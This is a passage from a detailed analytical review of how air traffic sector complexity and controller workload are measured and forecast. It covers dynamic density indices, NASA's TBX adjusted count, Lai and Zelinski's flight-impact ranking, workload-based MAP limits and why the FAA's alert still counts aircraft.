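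However, a forecast can be stable because it contains little information. A model that always predicted the average rating, for example, would be perfectly stable. As the error variance grows, the best weights shrink toward zero and the forecast approaches that average, whatever the traffic. The new equation seems to have moved some way in this direction. Its highest forecast in the test was apparently about 5.2, so an alert set at a predicted 6 would never have gone off, even though the average rating of the hardest traffic reached 6.2.

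The correlation of 0.633 is also suspiciously high. It slightly exceeds the 0.624 for present traffic, although traffic two hours away cannot be easier to assess than traffic already in the sector. One possible reason is that the candidate terms included the sector's volume, altitude layer and center, which don't change in two hours. An equation with such terms can correctly rate one sector as harder than another without forecasting the day's traffic. The count equation lacked this information, so part of its disadvantage may be unrelated to forecasting. A better test would be whether the complexity equation could distinguish a sector's hard half-hours from its easy ones two hours ahead, but Kopardekar and Magyarits do not report this.

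Adding look-ahead time as a separate term also has a limited effect. It shifts all forecasts made equally far ahead by the same amount, but leaves the weights of the other terms unchanged. A conflict counts the same at 10 minutes as at two hours, so its weight is probably too low at 10 minutes and too high at two hours. Separate equations for different look-ahead times would avoid this compromise.

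### MITRE's test of predictability

Masalonis and colleagues tested how far ahead each of the 41 measures could be forecast. They replayed archived traffic and, at every minute, forecast all the measures for each of the next 120 minutes. For each measure, they found the shortest look-ahead time at which the correlation between forecast and actual values dropped below 0.3, and treated a longer time as a sign of greater predictability.

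The limit is lenient, since a correlation of 0.3 means the forecast explains only 9% of the variance. A constant error also doesn't affect correlation. Forecasts that were always 24 points too low, like those for the worst Fort Worth departure sector, could still pass if they rose and fell at the right times.

Several of Wyndemere's terms are easier to forecast because they use the highest value over a period. Suppose the software forecasts a conflict at 12:30 and it occurs at 12:34. A measure that counts conflicts minute by minute is wrong at both 12:30 and 12:34. A measure that takes the highest value over the next ten minutes shows the conflict from 12:20 to 12:30 in the forecast and from 12:24 to 12:34 in reality, so the two agree for seven of the eleven minutes. Masalonis and colleagues consider such a forecast still valid for operations, because a traffic manager can use a warning that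 is a few minutes off. However, this measure is less precise about when the difficult period begins and ends.

### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

According to *Bayesian Network Modelling of ATC Complexity Metrics* (Gomez Comendador, Arnaldo Valdés and colleagues, 2019), newer methods use more data than earlier complexity measures and treat arrival times as uncertain, which those measures did not do properly. The UK study forecasts the number of relevant pairs, meaning pairs of aircraft that the controller must separate or at least watch closely together. For each aircraft, it calculates the probability of being on each leg of its route at a given minute. It then multiplies the probabilities for two aircraft by the share of past pairs on the same two legs that were relevant. If the probabilities are 50% and 40% and the past share is 30%, the pair adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the forecast.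 A short delay changes this number slightly, whereas it might reverse a yes-or-no conflict forecast.

The researchers tested the method on a busy sector above London for ten hours of one day in May 2025. The forecast made 45 minutes ahead had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual number of relevant pairs, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the aircraft count. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of moments ranked by one quantity matches their order when ranked by another. The results at 30 minutes were almost identical.

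This is a clear improvement in forecasting interactions, but it does not show that workload forecasts improve as much. The researchers used their own software to identify relevant pairs in both the past data and the test, which favored their method over the count. The software was reasonably accurate in a separate check against two controllers, where 84% of the aircraft it marked were relevant and it found 84% of the relevant ones. The look-ahead time is still well short of two hours, partly because the flight data the method uses become available only about an hour before an aircraft reaches the sector.

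Other forecasts still use aircraft counts. According to *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a tool in use in the UK shows counts for each sector up to four hours ahead, alongside a linear complexity model adjusted to the sector. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) also uses short-term aircraft counts as its measure of demand.

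*A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues at Boeing, 2025) describes a machine-learning model that forecasts aircraft counts for 1,534 US sectors. The researchers note that dynamic density needs many inputs that are not usually available in daily operations. Their model uses only the date, time and weather, so its forecasts reflect a sector's usual traffic rather than the flights actually planned. It was most accurate in the quietest and busiest sectors and least accurate in those with about 100 to 200 flights a day. In the quietest sectors, it could score well by always forecasting zero. The researchers chose test cases at random, so the model may have been trained on the periods just before and after those it was tested on.

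The FAA introduced a forecasting system, SMART, over Washington in September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion. By November it covered all 22 centers, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The inputs include weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, and FAA specialists check the system's recommendations before passing them on. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that the first 180 rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Those figures measure the benefit of the chosen routes, not how accurately SMART forecasts a sector's traffic or its controllers' workload.

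## Turning an index into a limit and a decision

Even with an accurate forecast of dynamic density, a traffic manager has to decide what to do about a high value, an objection Masalonis and colleagues raised in 2003. If the forecast count is three aircraft over a sector's limit, the manager can remove three flights, but the remedy is not obvious when an abstract index is over its limit.

In the earlier example with ten aircraft, the harder version of the traffic scored 24.0 with the regression weights. Removing an aircraft in steady cruise lowers the score by 0.79. Removing one of the two aircraft in conflict lowers it by at least 4.49, because the other aircraft is then no longer in conflict either. A traffic manager who knows only that the score is four points too high therefore cannot tell whether to remove one flight or six.

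A count avoids this difficulty by treating all flights alike. When a sector is three flights over its limit, removing any three clears the alert, but this may not reduce the workload much if the controller would hardly have noticed those three and the conflict remains in the sector.

Masalonis and colleagues therefore looked for a few measures that traffic managers could view separately to see which factor was causing the trouble. They asked the managers what they would use.

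### What eight traffic managers wanted to see

The researchers interviewed five traffic managers from the Kansas City center and three from the Indianapolis center. Each rated the importance of 16 factors to their decisions, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The interviewers asked them to disregard how well anyone could forecast each factor. These are some of the average ratings:

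| Factor | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Predicted peak number of aircraft | 4.63 |
| Share of the sector's capacity lost to severe storms | 4.63 |
| Weather at busy destination airports | 4.63 |
| Traffic at the same altitudes on merging or crossing flows | 4.50 |
| Traffic at the same altitudes and close together | 3.88 |
| Time spent above the MAP | 3.75 |
| Merging or crossing point near the sector boundary | 2.63 |
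| Merging or crossing at narrow angles | 2.43 |
| Traffic off its usual routes | 2.25 |

With eight people, the difference between 4.63 and 4.50 is one person changing one answer by one point, so the traffic managers considered crossing traffic about as important as the peak count. Two of the three factors tied for first place concern weather, which Laudeman's equation leaves out.

Controllers find narrow crossing angles difficult, but traffic managers have a different job, which may explain the low ratings at the bottom of the table. Several traffic managers said they would not reroute flights just to avoid a narrow crossing or a merge near a boundary, although some would avoid creating one when rerouting for another reason. Most considered these factors useful when planning a reroute. Some complexity terms may therefore be more useful for checking a plan than for triggering an alert.

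The interviewers also showed the traffic managers a bar chart with four measures of a sector's workload, each colored by whether it exceeded its own threshold. Some preferred a single number, partly because they were used to the peak count, and some worried that too many factors would slow decisions down. Others thought the bars would help them judge whether a sector with an alert was "really red," as one put it. A sector with all four bars high might need several restrictions, while a sector with only one high might need none.

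A third design, which let the traffic manager choose between the count, a combined index and the bars, received favorable comments. However, people were commenting on pictures and had not managed traffic with any of the displays. Masalonis and colleagues called for simulations to compare them.

### Ranking flights by their effect on the score

Six years later, Lai and Zelinski, in *Simplified Dynamic Density Based Capacity Estimation*, described a way to find out which flights to remove. Their index is a weighted sum of seven terms, calculated from the traffic in a 15-minute period:

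| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 2.2 |
| Altitude changes | 0.2 |
| Aircraft close together | 1.2 |
| Crossings of the sector boundary | 0.4 |
| Variance of headings | 0.0005 |
| Variance of speeds | 0.0005 |
| Traffic density | 30,000 |

The density weight is so large because the number of aircraft per unit of volume is tiny. Lai and Zelinski treat a sector as overloaded when its score exceeds 70, which is meant to represent peak traffic on a day with good weather. The weights came from human-in-the-loop simulations of a generic airspace. Lai and Zelinski used them for high-altitude sectors in 20 centers but acknowledged that the right values might differ between centers.

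The impact of a flight is the amount by which the score falls without it:

Impact of a flight = (score with all flights) − (score without that flight)

Suppose 19 aircraft pass through a sector of 30,000 cubic nautical miles, all with the same heading and speed. If the density weight is meant for cubic nautical miles, each aircraft adds one point through density. If each close pair counts once, the score might be:

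| Contribution | Points |
|---|---|
| 19 aircraft | 41.8 |
| Density | 19.0 |
| 5 altitude changes | 1.0 |
| 5 close pairs | 6.0 |
| 20 boundary crossings | 8.0 |
| Total | 75.8 |

The sector is 5.8 points over the limit. Three of its flights have these impacts:

- A level flight with no close neighbors crosses the boundary once. Its impact is 2.2 + 1 + 0.4 = 3.6.
- A climbing flight with no close neighbors crosses the boundary twice. Its impact is 2.2 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 4.2.
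- A level flight close to three others crosses the boundary once. Its impact is 2.2 + 1 + 3.6 + 0.4 = 7.2.

Removing the third flight lowers the score to 68.6. To keep that flight, the traffic manager would have to remove both of the others. If one removal is not enough, the computer has to rank the flights again, because the removed flight's three neighbors have each lost a close pair and now have a lower impact.

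The same calculation works for any index that a computer can recalculate without a given flight, so it answers much of MITRE's objection. But the ranking depends on the weights. In the example, 60.8 of the 75.8 points come from the number of aircraft in the sector. Each aircraft adds 3.2 points by being there, and a climb adds only 0.2 more, whereas the Oakland controllers had given altitude changes almost three times the weight of the aircraft itself. Unless one climb counts several times in the 15 minutes, this ranking would almost never select a flight because it was climbing. The ranking also doesn't account for how hard each flight would be to move. The flight with the highest impact may already be in the air with no good alternative route.

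### Shorter delays with limits from the same day

Lai and Zelinski converted the threshold of 70 into a limit on the aircraft count in two ways, instead of using it directly to restrict traffic.

For the fixed limit, they simulated a day's traffic with the published MAPs and calculated each sector's score for every 15-minute period. The limit was the highest count in any period with a score of 70 or less. One Cleveland sector reached this count, 13, at about 10 a.m., so its limit was 13 for the whole day.

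The computer updated the variable limit every 15 minutes, using forecast traffic for the next six hours. If a sector's score exceeded 70, the computer removed the highest-impact flights one by one until the score was low enough. If the peak count of the remaining flights was above the published MAP, that count became the new limit. Otherwise the published MAP stayed in force.

The researchers tested both methods on 46,811 flights from April 21, 2005, a busy day with good weather. They also tested the old rule that calculates a MAP from average flight time. One set of simulations had unlimited airport capacity and the other used the airports' actual capacity. The table shows the average delay in minutes, counting only delayed flights:

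| Source of the sector limits | Unlimited airport capacity | Actual airport capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Published MAP | 2.59 | 7.48 |
| Flight-time rule, fixed | 4.15 | 8.98 |
| Flight-time rule, variable | 2.71 | 7.42 |
| Simplified dynamic density, fixed | 0.36 | 6.38 |
| Simplified dynamic density, variable | 0.74 | 6.83 |

The fixed limit from the index cut average delay by 86% when airport capacity was unlimited but by only 15% when it was realistic. The total saving was similar in both cases, at about 41,000 and 36,000 minutes. The percentages differ because airports caused most of the delay in the realistic case, and a better sector limit cannot reduce that delay.

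These gains are partly circular. If a sector's score never exceeded 70, its fixed limit is its highest count of the day. The researchers then simulated the same day's flights again, so the limit was almost certain to fit them. For example, a sector with a published MAP of 14 might have peaked at 16 aircraft with a score of 65. Its new limit would be 16, and most of the delay caused by the old one would disappear. This can happen only if sectors sometimes exceeded their MAPs in the first simulation. They evidently did, since the highest new limit was 26 and the highest published MAP was 25.

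The same circularity affects another result. Lai and Zelinski divided each sector's peak demand by its limit and treated a ratio of 1 as ideal. The average was 1.03 for the fixed limits and 0.83 for the published MAPs, and they took this as evidence that the fixed limits were the best. But a limit equal to the day's highest count gives a ratio of about 1 by construction. A quiet sector that peaked at 9 aircraft would get a limit of 9, which would delay flights on a busier day even if the score stayed far below 70.

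The fixed limit also discards much of the information in the index. For example, a sector might have 13 aircraft twice in a day, once with a score of 68 and once with 82. A limit of 13 based on the easier period would also permit the harder one.

The variable limit has a different bias because, as described, it can rise above the published MAP but never fall below it, so it could hardly have increased the total delay. The limit can also be higher for harder traffic. Suppose a sector with a MAP of 14 has a forecast peak of 18 aircraft and a score of 76. If removing two flights brings the score below 70, the limit rises to 16. If the same 18 aircraft had a score of 69, the sector would not count as overloaded and the limit would stay at 14.

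The simulation's traffic management software could not use the ranking to choose which flights to delay, so it might have delayed two easy flights and let the two hardest ones through. Lai and Zelinski measured delays, aircraft counts and limits, but not how often sectors went above 70 under the new limits. The delays alone are not enough to tell whether the new limits were better or just looser, because removing all sector limits would have reduced delays even further.

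The limits were not looser everywhere, since most of the fixed ones were between 13 and 15, while the most common published MAPs were 15, 18 and 20. The largest gain was at the Miami center, where the average delay fell by 6.8 minutes with unlimited airport capacity. The published limits there may have been too strict or, as Hanson and colleagues later inferred, staff may have had good reasons for them. A fairer test would derive the limits from one set of days, apply them to other days, and check controllers' workload as well as delays.

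### Adjusting the count instead of the limit

Trajectory-Based Complexity, or TBX, keeps the existing kind of limit and adjusts the aircraft count. In *Trajectory-Based Complexity (TBX)* (2011), Prevot and Lee describe the adjusted count as a "feels like" value. If 18 aircraft in a stormy sector take as much work as 22 in normal conditions, the TBX value is 22. Li and Hansman proposed a similar modified count in 2009.

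Prevot and Lee needed a measure for NASA simulations of future air traffic control, in which traffic managers would reroute aircraft while the simulation ran. They found the existing indices unsuitable because researchers had mostly fitted them to recorded data. The indices also fluctuated when calculated from forecasts and were hard to translate into actions.

To calculate TBX, experts first define nominal conditions, under which the aircraft count alone is a good guide to workload. For high-altitude airspace, Prevot and Lee chose a sector of 100 by 100 nautical miles with a count equal to 80% of its MAP. In this sector, 20% of the aircraft are climbing or descending, 10% are in a predicted conflict, and none is heading into a storm. The general formula, which Toy also sets out, is

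TBX = (aircraft count) × (product of the primary adjustments) + (nominal count) × (weighted average of the secondary adjustments − 1).

Under nominal conditions, every adjustment equals 1, so TBX equals the aircraft count. Prevot and Lee limit each adjustment to between 0 and 2 so that no single factor can dominate.

The primary adjustments multiply the count, because their effect grows with the number of aircraft:

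- *Sector volume.* Smaller sectors raise the value and larger ones lower it. The effect is mild, because the formula raises the ratio of the volumes to the power of 0.15. Halving the volume increases the count by only about 11%.
- *Weather.* The adjustment is 1 + 2 × (aircraft heading into a storm) / MAP. If these aircraft equal half the MAP, the count doubles.

The secondary adjustments add or subtract an amount that depends less on the count. They cover the number of aircraft changing altitude, the number of conflicts predicted inside the sector, the number of aircraft in the sector with a predicted conflict anywhere ahead, and the share of aircraft without a digital data link, since controllers must instruct these aircraft by voice. Conflict forecasts are unreliable beyond 20 or 30 minutes, so TBX leaves them out at longer look-ahead times.

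Toy used a shorter version in which the only secondary adjustment is

1 + 2 × (predicted conflicts / MAP − 0.05).

Suppose a sector of nominal size has a MAP of 18, so its nominal count is 14.4. It has 14 aircraft, three of them heading into a storm, and two predicted conflicts. The weather adjustment is 1 + 2 × 3/18 = 1.33, which raises the count from 14 to 18.7. The conflict adjustment is 1.12, which adds 14.4 × 0.12, or about 1.7. TBX is therefore 20.4, more than two above the MAP, even though the aircraft count is four below it.

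TBX looks like a number of aircraft, but removing one flight does not necessarily lower it by one. If the traffic manager removes a flight heading into the storm, and the conflicts remain, TBX falls by 2.8, to 17.6, which puts the sector back under its limit. Removing a flight that avoids the storm lowers TBX by only 1.3, so the traffic manager would need to remove two such flights to get under the limit. The rule "three over means remove three" therefore no longer holds. TBX makes the size of the problem easier to understand, but choosing which flights to remove still requires something like Lai and Zelinski's ranking.

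Prevot and Lee give an example in which TBX would change the decision. They simulated three Kansas City sectors, each with a MAP of 24, and sector 90 had the most worrying aircraft count. A traffic manager using only the counts might have sent some of its flights through sector 98. According to TBX, all three sectors would soon be over the limit because of a storm. Sector 98's small size and the many aircraft changing altitude there also contributed. Prevot and Lee suggest assigning a second controller to each of two sectors and keeping two or three aircraft out of all three sectors.

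### The 2010 simulation with mixed equipment

NASA tested TBX in May 2010 with simulated traffic in four high-altitude Kansas City sectors. Depending on the run, 10%, 50% or 90% of the aircraft had a data link. Controllers could send route changes to these aircraft electronically, and software handled the change of radio frequency when the aircraft moved to the next sector. According to *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multi-Sector Planning* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011), the study used eight one-hour runs, each combining heavy traffic with storms. Six current FAA staff took part, and retired controllers filled the other positions.

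Lee and Prevot, in *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments*, explain how NASA set the limit. Earlier simulations had suggested that a controller could handle 24 aircraft if all had the data link, while the MAP for the same sectors without it averaged about 18. An aircraft without the link therefore seemed to take a third more work (24/18 = 1.33), and experts found this reasonable. During the runs, traffic managers and supervisors rerouted flights when the forecast TBX value went above the limit. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every five minutes. These were the averages:

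| Aircraft with the data link | Aircraft count | TBX | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 17 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 20 | 2.6 |

The correlation with workload was 0.967 for TBX and −0.913 for the aircraft count. The second correlation was negative partly because traffic managers in the simulation used TBX to decide how many aircraft to let in, so they removed more when each aircraft took more work. It does not mean that more aircraft made the work easier.

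The correlation of 0.967 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The published significance levels match a calculation with only six data points. With so few points, almost any measure that ranked the three equipment levels correctly would have had a high correlation.

The averages show an error in the weights. Traffic managers kept TBX at a similar level in all three conditions, so workload ratings should have been similar too if TBX were accurate. But the average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.6, while TBX fell only from 22 to 20. Lee and Prevot concluded that TBX should add more weight for aircraft without the data link.

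The traffic managers seem to have noticed this during the runs. They told Smith and colleagues that when a sector was "going red" because of aircraft with the data link, they would "let it ride," since these were "not a big deal" for the controllers. They could see why a value was high by clicking on it in the forecast table, which highlighted the aircraft that contributed to it. They could also try out a new route before sending it to the controller. These tools address MITRE's objection more directly than the TBX formula does, and they could work with other indices.

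In *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Flow-Based Trajectory Management*, Smith, Prevot and colleagues (2011) report that participants used TBX as a "modified aircraft count," as its designers had intended. But supervisors still needed to watch the controllers. One supervisor, working at the planning screens in the corner of the room, noticed too late that a controller needed help. Supervisors also said that with 90% of aircraft on data link, they could no longer tell from a controller's voice how busy the controller was.

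### An adjustment that was too large

A second simulation, in July 2011, tested high-altitude corridors through the Cleveland center's airspace. The limit was 22 aircraft under nominal conditions. NASA told traffic managers to keep TBX at or below 25, and supervisors then worked toward 22. Controllers rated their workload every three minutes.

Without corridors, conditions were close to nominal, and both TBX and the aircraft count followed workload fairly well. The count was less useful when the corridors contained only aircraft with the data link. It rose to 25 and stayed above 22 for long periods, but workload rarely exceeded 4, which the rating guidelines defined as acceptable. A traffic manager using the count would have removed several flights unnecessarily.

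TBX had the opposite problem because its designers had assumed that controllers could ignore these corridor aircraft, so the formula effectively subtracted them. With 22 aircraft in a sector, 10 of them in corridors, TBX would be only about 12. In one of the two sectors for which Prevot and Lee report results, TBX was far too low for the workload controllers reported. Controllers said they could ignore a corridor aircraft only if no other traffic was trying to cross and the aircraft did not have to leave the corridor within the sector. About half of the corridor aircraft met both conditions.

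This error is more dangerous than an unnecessary alert, because traffic managers might send more flights into a sector that is already busy. Prevot and Lee reduced the adjustment after the study, and the recalculated values matched workload much better. But they corrected the formula using the same runs where they had found the error, so the better match does not show that the new formula would work on other traffic.

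Toy's experiment at Delft tested TBX outside NASA. Sixteen aerospace students, none of them trained controllers, managed simulated traffic in a large, imaginary sector and rated their workload. TBX matched the ratings only after Toy shifted it by 800 to 1,100 seconds (about 13 to 18 minutes) of simulated time. Without the shift, the correlations were low, zero or negative.

TBX peaked later than workload because it follows the number of aircraft present. The students resolved conflicts as aircraft arrived, and many of these aircraft then stayed in the sector needing little attention. An alert based on TBX would have come after the hardest period. TBX also differed little between orderly streams and aircraft arriving from all directions, although the students found the latter harder.

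Toy considers the results promising, but he chose the size of each shift after seeing the data, which makes a good match easier to find. But the experiment may be unfair to TBX, because all aircraft flew at one altitude, the simulation ran at four times normal speed, and the shortened formula left out several factors. Still, the delay may not be limited to students, since experienced controllers also work ahead of the traffic.

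### Reading the number and setting the threshold

In both methods, the traffic manager compares an aircraft count with a limit. Lai and Zelinski change the limit and keep the actual count, while Prevot and Lee adjust the count and keep the limit. A traffic manager who sees a new limit of 13 can't tell from it why the limit isn't 15. With TBX, the display shows the actual count beside the adjusted one, so a traffic manager who sees 14 aircraft and a TBX value of 20 can tell that the problem is not just the number of flights, but still has to look at the aircraft or the weather map to find the cause.

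Lai and Zelinski's ranking shows more clearly which flights to move. They suggest giving traffic managers a list of flights in order of impact, along with the periods of high load. A similar list could be made for TBX. In the storm example, it would rank flights heading into the storm (an impact of 2.8) above the others (1.3). Traffic managers would then have a familiar scale and a way to choose flights.

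The two methods also differ in who would set the limit. For simplified dynamic density, researchers chose a single threshold of 70 for all the sectors they studied. A center that disagreed would have trouble proposing another number, because its staff have years of experience with aircraft counts and none with these scores. TBX could keep each facility's MAP, which reflects local judgment. Experts would still have to define the nominal conditions and set the size of every adjustment, and the corridor simulation showed that they can easily get an adjustment wrong.

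Keeping the existing MAPs could also mean counting the same difficulty twice. Suppose a facility has already lowered a sector's MAP from 18 to 14 because the sector has only half the nominal volume. TBX would then raise a count of 13 to 14.4 for the same reason, putting the sector over its limit. Prevot and Lee mention adapting the size adjustment to each sector or changing the MAP instead, either of which could avoid this. Their simulations did not show how often this would happen, because NASA used limits of 22 to 24, set for future equipment, instead of the MAPs then in force.

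## Why the US alert still counts aircraft

The FAA's alert still compares a forecast aircraft count, rather than a dynamic density score or an adjusted count such as TBX, with the sector's MAP. But the FAA has changed how it sets the MAP. *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), an FAA notice that took effect on November 26, 2018, replaced the table of average flight times with a "workload-based methodology" that the agency had developed with MITRE.

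### What the FAA adopted

The FAA listed three faults in the old calculation, which dated from 1995. The calculation ignored differences between sectors in workload and complexity, did not adjust when a sector's workload changed over time, and covered only single sectors, although centers often run several as one. Hanson and colleagues had raised the first and third faults two years earlier.

Under the FAA's current order, a nationally developed workload model provides a baseline MAP for each sector. A center can change the baseline if representatives of its traffic managers and the controllers concerned agree, and the traffic managers must record the reason. The order no longer contains the old allowance of three aircraft up or down. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2026), an update to the order that took effect in January 2026, replaced no pages in the MAP chapter.

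Facilities must report on a sector's activity for each red alert and for the more serious yellow ones, and later assess whether the decision to act or not was right. If a sector goes on alert at the same time every day and traffic managers repeatedly have to restrict flights, the center must look for a permanent solution, such as redrawing the sector or spreading the traffic out. If it can't do this itself, it refers the problem to a regional office.

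A Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) from a workload model can reflect the traffic a sector usually has, but the alert still responds the same way to two afternoons with the same count, even if one is harder to control. Traffic managers can lower the MAP for the harder afternoon, but they have to notice the difficulty themselves.

### How a workload model produces a count

Neither the notice nor the order gives the model's equations. *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier model that shows how such a calculation can work. They built it at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with FAA funding, but it may not be the one the FAA adopted.

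The model estimates what fraction of their time a sector's controllers are busy. According to Welch and colleagues, the old 36-second rule covered only the work of accepting aircraft and handing them on. Their model adds up four kinds of work:

- *Background work* is the same however many aircraft are present.
- *Recurring tasks*, such as monitoring, grow in proportion to the aircraft count.
- *Handovers* also grow in proportion to the count, and they are more frequent when aircraft cross the sector quickly.
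- *Conflicts* grow with the square of the count, because each additional aircraft can conflict with all the others. They are also more frequent in a small sector.

With N aircraft in the sector, the fraction of time is

G = b + (r / P) × N + (t / T) × N + (c / Q) × N²

Here b is the background work, r is the time a recurring task takes, and P is the average time between repeats of that task. The time a handover takes is t, and the average time an aircraft spends in the sector is T. Q is the sector's volume, and c depends on the required separation, how fast aircraft approach each other and how long a conflict takes to resolve. The sector's capacity is the value of N at which G reaches the highest safe level.

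Welch and colleagues set b at 0.1 and P at 600 seconds, and their best fit gave 9 seconds for a recurring task and 14 for a handover. Suppose that aircraft spend 600 seconds in a sector, that c / Q is 0.001, and that controllers can safely be busy 80% of the time. The workload for 7 and 14 aircraft is then:

| Work | 7 aircraft | 14 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recurring tasks | 0.11 | 0.21 |
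| Handovers | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Conflicts | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The limit is 13 aircraft, which give a total of 0.77, because 14 are slightly too many. The old rule would have allowed 17 for the same flight time. If the sector had half the volume but the same flight time, conflicts would take twice as much work and the limit would fall to 11.

The formula also shows why the old rule tended to set the limit too high in both small and large sectors. In small sectors, the rule did not account for the many conflicts. In large sectors, aircraft stay longer and handovers are less frequent, but each aircraft needs monitoring throughout its stay.

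Welch and colleagues account for climbs and descents in the model's conflict term. They increase the vertical distance at which two aircraft count as in conflict, in proportion to the share of flights that change altitude by more than 2,000 feet. If this raised c by half in the example, the limit would drop from 13 to 12. The model matched actual traffic less well for altitude changes than for flight time or volume, and the researchers planned to add another term.

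The 9 and 14 seconds are the values that best matched the highest aircraft counts in each sector on the ten busiest days at each center in 2007, a total of 9,170 daily peaks. The researchers did not time any controllers. About 95% of these peaks were at or below the model's capacity, but this does not measure the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the fitting procedure to reach a percentage they had chosen.

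Different combinations of times can produce nearly the same limits. In an earlier fit, switching between two good combinations changed the average capacity by only 2%, but reduced the estimated conflict work by 34% and increased the handover work by 24%. The model therefore estimates the number of aircraft more reliably than the sources of workload. It is adequate for setting a MAP, but not for deciding which part of the controller's job to automate.

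The peaks also partly reflect the limits already in force. If traffic managers kept a sector below a MAP that was too low, its recorded peak would understate how many aircraft its controllers could have handled. Fitting one set of times to all sectors reduces this problem, since similar sectors with higher limits also influence the result. But a high peak shows only that controllers handled the traffic, and they may have been close to overload.

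Welch and colleagues also proposed a weather alert alongside the existing one. The model would estimate, up to two hours ahead, how much of its normal capacity a sector would keep when storms blocked part of it. One flag would mark sectors with 50% to 75% of their capacity left and another those with less than 50%. To keep the flags from switching on and off, the system would clear a flag only after one, two or three consecutive forecasts fell below the threshold, requiring more forecasts at longer look-ahead times. This would let the limit follow the weather during the day while traffic managers kept counting aircraft.

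### Changing the alert rule instead

Gilbo and colleagues at the Volpe Center changed the rule that turns minute-by-minute forecasts into an alert, but kept both the count and the MAP. Their rule sets how many overloaded minutes, consecutive or not, are needed to start an alert and how many consecutive normal minutes are needed to end it. "Three on, three off" sets both numbers at three.

In one hour of the forecast for the sector with a MAP of 15, the existing rule put all 60 minutes on alert. "Three on, three off" put 23 minutes on alert, in one stretch of 3 minutes and another of 20, and did not raise an alert for a single overloaded minute early in the hour. Other settings changed the result only slightly. With "three on, five off," the two alerts merged into one of 27 minutes, because only four normal minutes separated them. With "five on, three off," only the 20-minute alert remained.

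In a larger set of forecasts from 2009 and 2010, "three on, three off" cut total alert time from 17,610 minutes to 4,007 and the number of alerts from 783 to 518. A large drop in alert time was almost certain, because the existing rule rounds every overload up to at least 15 minutes. The comparison does not show whether the remaining alerts matched the periods that controllers found hard.

Traffic managers would still have to look at the shorter overloads, so Gilbo and colleagues suggested showing these as separate "short-term alerts," perhaps in pink. Managers could then see how serious an overload was, but this would also bring back some of the alerts that the new rule had removed.

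In 2014 they still listed as open questions whether the FAA should put the rule into service, which settings it should use, and whether every sector should use the same ones. The current FAA order mentions only red and yellow alerts, but it covers what staff do rather than how the software works, so it doesn't show whether the FAA ever introduced the Volpe rule. The agency called the 2018 change the "initial phase" of improving the alert, which suggests that it planned further changes.

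### Why the FAA may have kept the count

In the 2018 notice, the FAA explains why it dropped the flight-time table but does not mention dynamic density. Researchers and traffic managers have documented several obstacles to using such an index. Some of these may have led the FAA to keep the aircraft count, but that is an inference.

MITRE's researchers objected in 2003 that traffic managers cannot tell from a high complexity index what to do, and some of the traffic managers they interviewed preferred a single familiar number. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues identify another obstacle, which is that many of the inputs are not usually available in daily operations.

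Hanson and colleagues, two of whom worked at the FAA, questioned whether even a new way of calculating the MAP would be worth the cost. They recommended a cost-benefit analysis first, because the Miami center already seemed to have corrected the formula's errors. They compared the MAPs of nine Miami sectors with the formula's average results over 20 weeks of data. Six MAPs differed from those averages by about 3 to 8 aircraft, three of them higher and three lower. A better formula would bring little benefit if it only reproduced these corrections. But they studied only one center and inferred why it had changed its MAPs, so other centers might have gained more.

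The FAA would also have had difficulty showing how much delay a poor MAP caused or how much a better alert would save. Hanson and colleagues wanted to trace delays and detours to individual sector alerts, but the records did not allow it. The FAA did not archive the forecasts that traffic managers had seen. Its delay database assigned delays to a whole center instead of a sector, and messages about reroutes did not give the cause. Recorded traffic could not replace the missing forecasts, because traffic managers had probably already reduced any overload.

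One inferred reason for keeping the count is that the index's advantage may have seemed too small to justify replacing it. In the two studies of controllers' ratings, the index explained 16 to 23 percentage points more of the variance than the count did. The gain over the actual alert may be smaller, because part of the index's advantage came from differences between sectors. The alert uses a different MAP for each sector, and a well-chosen MAP already allows for these differences. A fairer test would compare the index with how far the count is above or below the MAP.

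A stronger reason to keep counting aircraft is that forecasts of the count made an hour or more ahead are much more reliable than forecasts of conflicts and other complexity terms.

Local differences also complicate a national index, but they are no obstacle to keeping a count, because the MAP has long varied by sector.

I know of no way to put a figure on the cost of training and software, but the two changes clearly differ in scale.

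Setting a new Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) changes one number in an existing system. A complexity index would need software to predict conflicts and other complexity terms, a new display, and training for the people who use it.

Traffic managers can disregard an alert, which may also have made a better one seem less urgent. A false alarm takes up their time but does not automatically delay a flight. Being able to disregard alerts helps less when one fails to go off. If 12 aircraft are about to overload a sector with a MAP of 15, no alert prompts the traffic manager to look. The supervisor may notice once the traffic arrives, but by then it is too late to hold those flights on the ground.

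Forecast error and the unclear remedy are probably the most important of these reasons, because they affect the alert's main purpose, which is to limit traffic an hour or more ahead. The 2018 change avoids both problems because it requires no forecast of conflicts and an excess of three still means three aircraft too many.

### Complexity tools in Europe

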